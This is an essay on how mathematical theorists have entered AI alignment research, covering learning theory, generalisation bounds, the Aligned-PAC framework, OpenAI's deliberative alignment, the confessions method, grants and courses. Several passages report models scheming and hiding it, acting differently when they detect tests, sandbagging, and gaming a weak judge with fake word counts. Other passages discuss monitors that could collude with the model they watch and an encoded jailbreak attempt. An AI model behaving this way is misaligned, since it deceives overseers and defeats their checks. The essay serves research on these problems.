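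Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B, and prints H or T at each step. In A it prints H 80% of the time, in B only 20%, and after each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer starts with even odds. After an H, the probability that the machine was in A is 80%, and allowing for a possible switch, the probability that it is in A now is 74%. A second H raises this to 84%, but a T would lower it to 43%. This probability is the observer's belief state, and it contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. If η is the current belief as a row of probabilities, and T^(x) is a table that combines the chance of printing x with the chance of each move between states, the new belief is

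η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives this rule in a more general form.

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. As symbols arrive, the belief jumps around the triangle, and for some machines the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

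Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of such a machine with three hidden states, without ever showing it the states. They then recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates, and searched for a two-dimensional projection of these numbers that matched the correct beliefs. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that the projection closely resembled the predicted fractal and that networks with lower loss represented it better.

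The theory made an unusually exact prediction about the inside of a network, and the experimenters found the shape it predicted. But they knew what to look for because they had chosen the machine. Text from the internet has no known list of hidden states, and a full list would be impossibly long. The problem is more manageable if the hidden states split into independent parts. For five independent machines with three states each, a joint belief needs 242 numbers (3^5 − 1), while five separate beliefs need only ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* presents evidence that transformers learn the compact form. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents that respond to each other, and reports separate representations of the beliefs about each one.

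The evidence from large language models is much thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A group can have this shape by accident if each feature covers a different range of some ordinary variable. The search therefore also tested whether positions inside the shape predicted the model's behaviour better than any single feature did, and whether changing them had the expected effect. Only one group passed both tests.

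### Objections to singular learning theory

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows one path through parameter space. SGD could stop at a solution to which a Bayesian learner would assign very low probability, because it was easy to reach from the starting point. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two is a hypothesis. They cite earlier evidence for it and argue that their own experiments add to it, because they used the Bayesian theory to choose changes to the data, and those changes had the predicted effects under ordinary training. This is good evidence that the link holds for small models, but it doesn't show that it holds for long runs with many stages.

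Another response is to change the optimiser. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, physicists at Stanford, have a grant from UK AISI's Alignment Project to test Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. An ordinary optimiser behaves like a ball that loses energy to friction and settles in a valley, but this one never loses energy, so it keeps moving, and its designers can work out in advance how likely it is to be in each region. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project will test the method at a meaningful scale, along with a change to the transformer's attention blocks that may speed it up. It will also examine whether developers can use this predictability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. In Watanabe's formula, a low λ is an advantage whatever the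 solution does, so a simple but bad solution would be a danger.

A different criticism concerns what counts as simple. A critic on the Alignment Forum described a 15-parameter learner that fits polynomials of degree four. It satisfies the theory's assumptions, but the critic argued that it would favour a complicated function over a simple one. Murfet replied that many parameter settings in the example also give the zero function, so it was not obvious which function had the lower λ. The value of λ depends on how a network turns parameters into functions. The theory can compare two solutions in one network without explaining why the networks engineers build so often find useful solutions.

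The estimates are also in doubt. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task at 154 points in its training. They found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, so the sampled models no longer make the same predictions as the trained one. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, effects beyond ordinary curvature made up only about 0.03% of a typical estimate. Statisticians already measure curvature with Fisher information, so the newer theory added very little in this region.

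The same results partly support the standard estimate. Although it wandered, it tracked the model's progress in learning how far back the last unmatched bracket was, while none of the local measures did. At the end of training, estimates of λ for the model's 144 components also ranked them in roughly the same order as their importance, measured by removing each one (a correlation of 0.64). On natural text the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task, so larger tests could still make the estimate look better or worse.

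The computing power required is a smaller problem than accuracy. The Pythia study measured the model's response in at least 64 random directions for each of 22,176 combinations of component and training checkpoint. Doing this throughout the training of a leading model would be computationally demanding. But if weights computed on a small model continue to work on larger ones, as they did for Gemma, developers could do most of the measurement on small models, with much less computation.

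When it launched, Timaeus accepted that progress in the theory might also speed up capabilities, the same complaint people make about scaling laws. A method that chooses training data to produce a desired behaviour could be useful to any developer, but its value for safety is harder to show. UK AISI's list of open questions still includes whether λ can predict when a model becomes more or less honest, and a bias towards long answers is much easier to measure than deception. Resolution describes singular learning theory as a possible source of "knobs" for influencing a model during training. Developers would still need another method, such as debate, to decide how to set them.

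## Which tools and habits transferred poorly, and what did theorists do instead?

A developer using singular learning theory's "knobs" has to know which settings are good, and nobody can yet define that mathematically. Aaronson raised the same objection to relying on IP = PSPACE, and in his October 2025 talk he asked whether stating "this AI will do what I want" formally wasn't about 90% of the problem.

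He described recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, with researchers trying things, seeing what works and writing papers full of bar charts. This helps explain why he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute. The problems he has made headway on already contained a formal claim, such as that a text carries a watermark or that a random network's outputs are correlated. He had defended this way of choosing problems to Filan, saying that researchers who have neither a clear theory nor data should break off small pieces of the problem for which they have one or the other, as string theorists have done.

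### Many requirements instead of one goal

The learning theorists Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the most direct reply in *Alignment via Generalization*. They accept that nobody can write a goal such as "drive safely and comfortably" as one formula. They propose writing many specific requirements instead and asking whether a model that meets some of them will also meet unseen ones.

Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution of situations D, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. A distribution T over requirements stands for what people want. The aim of "Aligned-PAC" learning is to find a model h that minimises

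P[average loss of h on D > τ], for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn at random from T

Suppose one driving situation in 100,000 contains a serious hazard. Model A imitates human drivers slightly better than model B on ordinary roads, with an average loss of 0.100 against 0.101, but A hits half of the hazards and B hits 1%. If a collision counts as a loss of 1, the hazards add only 0.000005 to A's overall average loss, so A still looks better by that measure. With separate requirements for ordinary roads and hazards, A fails the hazard requirement however well it drives on ordinary roads.

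Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove how much testing a finished model needs. They score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the model exceeds the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the average score on training requirements with the average on all of T. To estimate the difference to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

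fresh requirements and test each on 1/ε examples, then do the same for N draws from the training requirements. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, that is 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. But 0.1 is a coarse standard, since a model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would score only 0.09. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A cleverer estimator, which checks many requirements roughly and a few in detail, makes the number of examples grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

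The theorem holds for any model, regardless of its size or how it was trained. But it is hard to find 350,000 requirements drawn independently from a distribution that represents what people want. If everyone who writes requirements forgets the same danger, T doesn't contain it and the test can't reveal it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list the choice of requirements as an open problem. They have still made the task easier, because people can write requirements like "stop fully at a stop sign" even though they can't write a formula for good driving.

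### Generalisation bounds and deep networks

Learning theorists could formally state that a deep network with low training error will also have low error on new data from the same source, but they could not prove it with their best-known tools.

The formulas for the spam filter show why. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the class H has about 2^(53 million) members. The formula that doesn't assume a perfect rule guarantees only that training and test error differ by at most 1,900 percentage points. A bound above 100 points is called vacuous because it holds for any classifier.

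Zhang and colleagues showed with a simple experiment that many subtler measures of the class would not give a better number. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, it had also reached 100% in training, but its test accuracy was about 86%, or 89% with standard aids such as randomly cropped images.

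The gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 points with random labels and 11 to 14 with the true ones. A bound that depends only on which functions the network can represent has to cover both cases, so it cannot be below about 90 points. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension or on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. It also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much an algorithm's output changes when one example does, because the standard version ignores the labels. A larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

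Theorists then tried bounds that depend on the solution that training finds. Many of these use the size of the trained weights or their distance from their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m rose, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights moved further during training. At these rates, ten times as much data gives 63% fewer errors but makes the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better when the network trained on larger batches.

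Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. It bounds the gap between training error and true error for every classifier in a set at once, including whichever one the learner picks. They constructed cases in which the set contains only classifiers that gradient descent really produces, all with a true error below, say, 1%, yet the best possible bound on the gap is still at least 99 percentage points. Since the true errors are tiny, a gap that large means that, for a typical training sample, some classifier in the set gets almost the whole sample wrong. The learner never picks that classifier for that sample, but the bound has to cover it. Nagarajan and Kolter left open whether uniform convergence works when developers add explicit penalties, for example on large weights.

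All this mattered little in practice, because anyone who only wants to know how often a finished classifier errs on photographs from the same source can test it on new ones. With 10,000 test images, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence, however many parameters the network has. But theorists lost an explanation of why networks generalise, and with it a way to predict when they won't.

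The bounds have since improved. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), theorists had non-vacuous results by 2017, but most of the early ones covered small models or required changes to the model. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) produced the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, some with nearly a billion parameters. They compressed the models more than a hundredfold so that the models fell within a small class of functions, but this severely reduced their performance.

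Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, avoided this by counting tokens instead of documents. Making the best use of computing power means training a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter can be rounded to three bits, the model stores only 0.15 bits per token, too little to have memorised them all, whereas the image classifier had more than 1,000 bits of parameters per photograph. In a typical case they describe, a model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 14% on its training text. Their theorem guarantees about 2% on new tokens for a rounded version of the model, compared with 0.002% for guessing, and the guarantee improves as models grow.

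Real language models lose far less than this between training and test, so the bound is loose, but it applies to a useful model. Zico Kolter, who worked on the 2019 and 2025 papers, now chairs the Safety and Security Committee at the OpenAI Foundation, which Christiano has joined. Much of what that committee has to judge is outside the scope of both papers, because it concerns how models act in situations absent from their training text.

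### Situations unlike the training data

Finzi and colleagues' theorem keeps the context fixed, so it covers redrawing the next token after a passage from the training text, but not a new kind of passage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, points out the same gap in classical bounds.

For Aaronson, this gap is, from one angle, the alignment problem itself. Any model a reputable company releases will have told its testers that it wants to be helpful and would never assist with a biological weapon. The testers want to know whether it will act that way after release or said so only because it recognised a test. Aaronson asked how anyone could begin to tell which is true without theorems about prompts unlike those in training.

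He would like results that do for unfamiliar data what PAC learning did for familiar data in the 1980s. He suggested starting with the cases where models succeed, since they often handle new kinds of input. The reason might be sparsity, meaning that the learned rule uses few features, or a preference for rules that separate the training examples by a wide margin.

Any such theorem needs an assumption that connects the old data with the new. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a cow detector whose training photographs all show cows on grass, and which then misses cows on sand. The photographs don't determine whether the detector should respond to the animal or the background. Assuming sparsity might not help, since "green" could well be a simpler rule than "cow".

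Aligned-PAC can handle sand by adding a requirement for it, but only if somebody thinks of sand. Its guarantee for requirements that nobody has thought of depends on their coming from the same source T as the ones used for testing, so the old assumption now applies to the requirements themselves. The theorem also assumes that the test situations are fair samples of each D. If they contain signs that no real user's request would contain, a model that can detect those signs can pass every test and behave differently in use.

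### Slow proofs and fast releases

Zhang and colleagues posted their experiment in November 2016, and Lotfi and colleagues' first non-vacuous bound for a pretrained language model followed seven years later, in December 2023. The obfuscated arguments problem dates from 2020, the year of GPT-3, and still had no good solution in 2026. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they concede that engineers found today's training methods mostly by trial and error and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

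Theorists also tend to prove results about older models than the ones companies now use. Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound on the Pythia models, which date from 2023. They had to drop the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed.

The best reply is that theorems don't go out of date. Valiant's 1984 guarantee holds for any learner that meets its conditions, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's test would work unchanged on a model nobody has built yet. Experimental results age faster. When OpenAI published a study of deception in its o3 and o4-mini models in September 2025, it had to add that the work predated GPT-5. Simon and colleagues also point out that theorists can help before they understand a whole model. Engineers already use scaling laws and rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. The delay may also shrink now that AI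 systems can find proofs.

### From blank paper to training runs

Barak is the clearest example of a theorist who changed his methods. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), he recalls that for a very long time his favourite activity was thinking about mathematical questions in front of a blank sheet of paper. In his best-known safety work at OpenAI, he and his colleagues develop methods for training language models and evaluate those methods by experiment.

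OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for teaching the company's reasoning models the text of its safety rules. Earlier methods used written rules only to label good and bad answers, so a model had to work out the rules from examples. In deliberative alignment, developers first train a model to be helpful, with no safety data. They then give it prompts together with the relevant rules, let it reason about how the rules apply, and keep the good responses. Next they delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on those prompts and responses, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. Finally they use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that is given the rules.

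In one example, a user asks about payments that the police can't trace, encodes the question with a simple letter substitution, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the question, considers the policy and refuses to answer. According to OpenAI, o1 did better than GPT-4o and two rivals' models both at resisting such tricks and at answering harmless requests that sound bad. Because the paper has 15 authors, it is stronger evidence that theorists can take part in this work than about what their theory adds.

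OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research later used the method against scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another aim. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules against deception, then measured how often the models took "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

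The tests covered more than 180 environments, built with different methods by researchers who had not made the training tasks. The results give an experimental answer to the question on which Aaronson found no theorems, but that answer looks weaker on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measurements are not directly comparable, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the second drop was smaller. One possible reason is that the training also made the models more aware of being tested. A model schemed more when the researchers edited that awareness out of its reasoning, and less when they wrote it in.

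### Confessions

Barak's more recent project starts from the fact that a model can learn to fool whatever judges its answers. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model answers as usual and then writes a confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have done, says whether the model's answer did it, and reports any doubts. The developers reward the confession only for honesty, and a model that cheated on the task keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for admitting it.

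The model might learn to fool the second judge too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to get this judge's reward, even if the judge is no harder to fool than the first. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time. A model trained on this reward will learn the trick. Now suppose that a false confession also fools its judge 50% of the time. A model that used the trick can point to it in its confession, and if the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, honesty gets more reward on average.

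To test this, they trained a model on writing tasks with strict word counts for each sentence, using a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at detecting broken rules in the answers. The same weak model also judged the confessions, but their accuracy kept rising to nearly 100%.

A complexity theorist will recognise the argument, although Barak and colleagues don't put it in these terms. Checking an answer for every possible fault is hard, but checking a fault that somebody has pointed out is easy, just as a list of a hundred compatible students is easy to check once somebody has found it. The analogy also shows that confessions are weaker when a model claims to have done nothing wrong, because innocence, unlike cheating, has no short proof.

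The results on other tests were more mixed. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure, but it seemed to get worse at this on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Most of those failures were borderline, in that the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against releasing high-scoring models. Models also confess less reliably to mistakes made out of confusion than to deliberate cheating. Monitors that read only the confession often did worse than monitors that read the model's reasoning, though the tests in that comparison were not designed for confessions. A confession also can't prevent misbehaviour by itself, because it comes after the act.

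Its main practical advantage is that the judge doesn't need to be given the correct answers. Developers can therefore add confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning, so as they use more computing power to train ability, they also use more to train honesty.

### Habits that survived the move

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, took a similar path from robust statistics, the subject of his doctoral research. In that field, an adversary corrupts part of the data before the statistician sees it. If a thousand measurements are all close to 10 and someone changes ten of them to a million, the average jumps to about 10,000 while the median hardly moves. Much of the theory is about finding a replacement for the median when each measurement has thousands of dimensions. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for examining other AI systems. These tools include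 agents that act as the adversary, searching for prompts that make the examined system behave badly.

Barak's team also kept an adversary. The researchers chose a judge they knew to be weak and let the model learn to exploit it, which tested confessions harder than a good judge would have. They also kept the habit of defining terms before counting. For each type of bad behaviour, they wrote a definition and sorted confessions into five categories, from naming the behaviour as a failure to denying it. The scheming study did something close to what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend by holding back whole kinds of test, not just individual examples. These researchers gave up the guarantee, because "near 100%" describes only the cases they tried and they have no theorem that covers new ones.

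Barak has also published essays on AI safety since 2022, and the latest relies heavily on precise definitions. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) introduces "bounded misalignment". A model misaligned in this way may misread a task, cheat on it or pursue it too eagerly, but its failures are related to the task. It doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. Barak's impression is that current models are misaligned only in this bounded way.

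If a monitor won't conspire with the model it watches, AI systems can monitor each other. Suppose each monitor misses 30% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, four monitors together miss less than 1%. Theorists use the same arithmetic when they repeat a random test until its error is negligible. But if all four monitors share a secret goal with the model, they may miss every bad action. They could also share blind spots without conspiring, as human judges in a debate could.

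Interactive proofs and debate assume that the verifier is the weaker party. Barak writes that under bounded misalignment there is no reason to trust weaker models more than stronger ones, so the monitor can be stronger than the model it monitors. That would remove much of the need for a clever protocol.

### Is theory worth the effort?

Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink as models become more capable, which he calls "a matter of execution and investment rather than new discoveries". He treats successive models as one continuous process and thinks misalignment is very unlikely to stay constant. If each generation were 10% less misaligned than the last, misalignment would fall to about an eighth of its starting level after 20 generations, and if each were 10% more misaligned, it would rise to almost seven times that starting level. He says it remains to be seen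 which will happen.

His evidence comes from experience with current models. An OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture produced 125 pages of summarised reasoning, so today's models can clearly carry out long plans, but he has not seen them scheme in the way the worst scenarios require. He acknowledges that scheming could appear in more capable models, and that some people think current models already scheme too skilfully to be detected. He proposes monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming while they are still bad at it.

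In his 2025 talk, Aaronson expressed the opposing fear that ideas that only work empirically may stop working against a superintelligence, when it matters most. OpenAI's scheming study supports him on one point. Engineers normally adjust a model until the bad outputs disappear, but OpenAI notes that with scheming, the outputs also disappear if the model has learned to hide better. The study could look for the difference only by reading the models' reasoning. More experiments of the same kind would not settle whether a model has stopped scheming or is hiding it, and at present no theorem would either. The argument therefore shows that theory is needed, but not that theorists can supply it.

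Simon and colleagues answer several objections from people who doubt that they can succeed. One objection is that able people have tried for decades. They reply that large networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that major sciences usually took decades. Another is that theory is too detailed to capture a model's goals. They partly agree, and place their own subject furthest from the study of a model's personality and goals, with interpretability in between. A third is that AI will understand itself before people do. They answer that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can read, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves.

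Much of this disagreement depends on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. In his interview with Filan, Aaronson described someone asking an early GPT model to write a sorting program with a hidden quirk in how it treated the number five. The program had a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson compared the model's ability to deceive to a preschooler's and expected something like a schoolchild's next, which would give researchers time to learn from each stage. Barak's plan for catching scheming early relies on the same expectation. Aaronson said that if the change came in a single step instead, he would tend to agree with the pessimists that the problem sounds impossible. He did not suggest that theorists would be better placed to solve it.

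## Did these moves change what either field works on?

Moving between fields doesn't necessarily change a researcher's work. A complexity theorist who wins an alignment grant might write the paper she was already planning and add a new introduction. A real change would be a problem, post, course or result that would not exist if the theorists had stayed in their original fields. Nobody can observe what would have happened then, so the number of grants or courses is weaker evidence than a new problem traceable to a particular person.

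### Public money for theory

UK AISI launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. A month later AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, invited users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, to the project's conference in London (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He said a core theme was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theoretical fields to work on safety, including newcomers. When a Lean user asked why the conference was interested in complexity theory, he linked to the research agenda. Aaronson gave his October 2025 talk at this conference.

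UK AISI's agenda has separate questions for each discipline, including complexity theory, cryptography and learning theory. According to *Our priority research areas*, the sections run roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and some are longer because UK AISI's staff and collaborators had worked on those topics. UK AISI also says it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. The agenda includes many questions about debate, which Irving helped invent and his team was studying. These questions are therefore good evidence that people who moved changed what alignment funders ask for.

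The first round awarded 60 grants, to about one in 13 applicants. By then, total funding had reached £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the programme could also provide computing power and advice from its own researchers.

It is harder to say how much of the money went to theory. UK AISI says the projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and it describes three of them. The Stanford physicists are working on a more predictable optimiser. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and information shape an AI system's behaviour, including what happens if its designers make it forget things. The third project, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is mainly engineering, but it borrows a format from interactive proofs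 in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi is leading a study of what data an agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Four of these five projects rely heavily on theory, but none is mainly about complexity theory or cryptography. UK AISI chose its three examples to show the programme's range, and Stanford was publicising its own staff, so these five can't show what share of all 60 grants went to theory.

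Two theorists on the programme's advisory board, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, have statements of support on UK AISI's website. Both praise "approaches that seek to get provable guarantees of alignment", and the surrounding sentences are also nearly identical, so the statements look more like one shared text than two independent opinions.

The programme's future has become less certain. In February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues left for Resolution the same year. Resolution's guaranteed funding is roughly three times the Alignment Project's total, but it mainly pays for Resolution's own staff and computing, so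 a professor who wants to try an alignment problem without leaving her university can't rely on it.

In the first round, UK AISI helped all 101 shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, then funded 60 of them. The other 41 had a detailed plan but no grant. In a few years, someone could measure the effect of the grants by comparing what the funded and unfunded applicants published. If most of the 41 did the research anyway, the grants changed little.

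### A problem that theorists did not have before

On the theory side, the evidence of change is strongest for individual problems. Aaronson wants his group at UT Austin to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers and has invited them to send him questions. ARC hopes to explain a trained network by recording structure as training proceeds, and Neyman, who works there, sent him one about whether a short record is always enough.

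In the abstract version, x is a long string of bits that stands for the training data and all the randomness in training. A fast function f turns x into a much shorter string, the trained model. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x) alone. Neyman asks whether there is always a digest of x, about as short as the model and quick to compute, that makes all those facts easy to compute.

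Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let

f(x) = b^x mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Suppose someone wants c^x mod N, where c is another power of b. In principle f(x) determines the answer, but finding it from f(x) alone seems to be hard. With x it is easy, because repeated squaring computes even huge powers quickly.

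The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest. For example, if N is 33, the primes are 3 and 11, and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If x is 1,234,567, the digest is 7. Both 4^1,234,567 and 4^7 leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so 7 can replace the longer number. With primes of 1,000 bits each, x would have a million bits and the digest only about 2,000.

But computing this digest requires (p − 1)(q − 1), and anyone who knows that number can factor N. Aaronson sees no other way to get a short digest that works for every c. If there is none, some training records can't be shortened in practice even though a short version exists. The example does not show that ARC's plan fails for neural networks, because it is artificial and a quantum computer could factor N.

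Complexity theorists can work on this question without caring about AI, but it came from someone trying to explain neural networks. Research on debate has also led to a problem in complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues began by asking how much a debate's judge must read, and ended with a possible route to better lower bounds on circuits. Both problems can be traced to alignment research, so they are better evidence of a change in theory than new courses are.

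### Two courses by two theorists

Theorists have also started teaching alignment, but they disagree about what belongs in a course. In autumn 2026 the learning theorist Aaron Roth taught an almost entirely theoretical graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania. The outline in Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* begins with RLHF as a way to combine many people's preferences. The readings include a 1955 paper on welfare economics and Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

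A small example shows why this interests theorists. Suppose three users rank three answers. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. RLHF usually gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce this cycle. Roth's course covers an alternative called a maximal lottery, a random mix of answers that no other answer beats on average. In this example, it gives each answer a probability of one third. The course also covers low-regret learning algorithms that find such mixes by playing against themselves. Later topics include calibration, debate, and a game about whether an AI system should let people switch it off.

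Barak's course at Harvard in autumn 2025 was very different. Its head teaching assistant describes it as the university's first course on AI safety (*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*). The schedule in Barak's *CS 2881R* lists thirteen sessions, on subjects such as language model training, jailbreaks, scheming, economic effects and military uses. None of the session titles names a branch of theory. Students had to be comfortable with proofs and information theory and able to train a neural network, and the plan was for a group to present an experiment at each session. Several guest speakers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

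Barak's earlier teaching was closer to Roth's. When he taught *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*, a coordinated seminar at MIT covered generalisation bounds and methods for proving what deep learning can't do. Barak, who took a job at OpenAI, now teaches a mostly empirical course, while Roth, who stayed at his university, teaches a theoretical one. This compares only two courses, and Barak's surveyed a whole field while Roth's covered a special topic. Still, the difference fits with Barak's change of methods at OpenAI and suggests that moving can change the theorist more than the field he joins.

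Other courses also differ in how much theory they contain. Hazan's *Teaching* lists a Princeton seminar on AI safety from autumn 2023 that covered game theory as well as interpretability. The Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* includes mathematical models of agents that seek power or accept correction. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* describes a month of full-time training, with exercises on singular learning theory, for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists who already have a degree. The course runs every second month, so it could train far more people than one professor's research group.

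Researchers also have a new place to publish, the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Kosoy, Murfet and Van Roy are among its eight senior editors, and Aaronson, Christiano and Irving are on its advisory board. The journal could matter a lot to a young theorist who needs publications to get a permanent post, because reviewers at a theory conference may find her paper off topic and those at a machine learning conference may want more experiments.

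### Results from people who stayed

Some theorists have taken up alignment problems without leaving their universities. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Roth and colleagues asked whether several misaligned AI systems can together serve a person as well as an aligned one. They proved that, under certain assumptions, competition between the systems can do this if some weighted average of the systems' goals matches the person's.

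Suppose a patient is choosing between two drugs. Drug A is worth 6 to her and drug B is worth 8, but she doesn't know this. The maker of each drug offers an AI adviser that adds 5 to the value of its own drug and subtracts 5 from its rival's. The first adviser values A at 11 and B at 3, and the second values A at 1 and B at 13. Neither adviser is trustworthy alone, but their values average to 6 for A and 8 for B, which is what the drugs are worth to the patient.

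If the patient is about to choose A, she will lose 2 compared with B, the better choice. The advisers' average will also fall by 2, so at least one of them must prefer B. Here the second adviser does, and it will show her any evidence it has that B is better. An outcome in which she is misled is therefore not an equilibrium.

This argument fails if the advisers share a bias. Suppose taking no drug is worth 9 to the patient, but both advisers subtract 5 from that option because neither company profits from it. Their average value for no drug is 4, so both may want her to take a drug she doesn't need. Adding advisers helps only if their biases differ, and models that different companies train on similar data by similar methods may share biases. UK AISI's warning about correlated human judges in debate applies here too.

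Carnegie Mellon University has a new centre for such work, CoRe Safe AI, whose researchers worry that focusing only on today's systems will distract people from future dangers. In slides titled *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer presents an impossibility theorem from a 2026 paper he wrote with the learning theorist Maria-Florina Balcan and others. According to the theorem, an assistant can't give well-meaning people as much help as possible, give ill-meaning people less than that, and also give advice that doesn't depend on who receives it.

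In Conitzer's example, one person asks how to make a coworker unhappy. Another suspects that a coworker is trying to make her unhappy, and asks what strategies to expect. A good answer to the second question also answers the first, so the first person can just ask the second question instead. The assistant must either hold something back from everyone or find out more about who is asking. The theorem doesn't establish which is better, but it implies that developers can't avoid the choice, however they word a safety policy.

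Balcan and Roth did not need a job at an AI company to prove these results, and Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan did not need one to write their 2022 paper on backdoors, four years before they founded a safety institute. So theory can change without theorists moving. The ideas may still have come from people who did move. Roth used Christiano's papers in his course, which suggests this.

### A new institute modelled on cryptography

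In August 2026, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and Kalai founded RESI in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to design safety into future AI systems instead of finding and patching failures. Their main precedent is their own field, cryptography. By RESI's account, people once invented ciphers and patched them after others broke them, and modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and built tools that met the definitions under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI also cites aviation, where engineers relied on crashes and repairs until they could model problems such as turbulence well enough to design for them.

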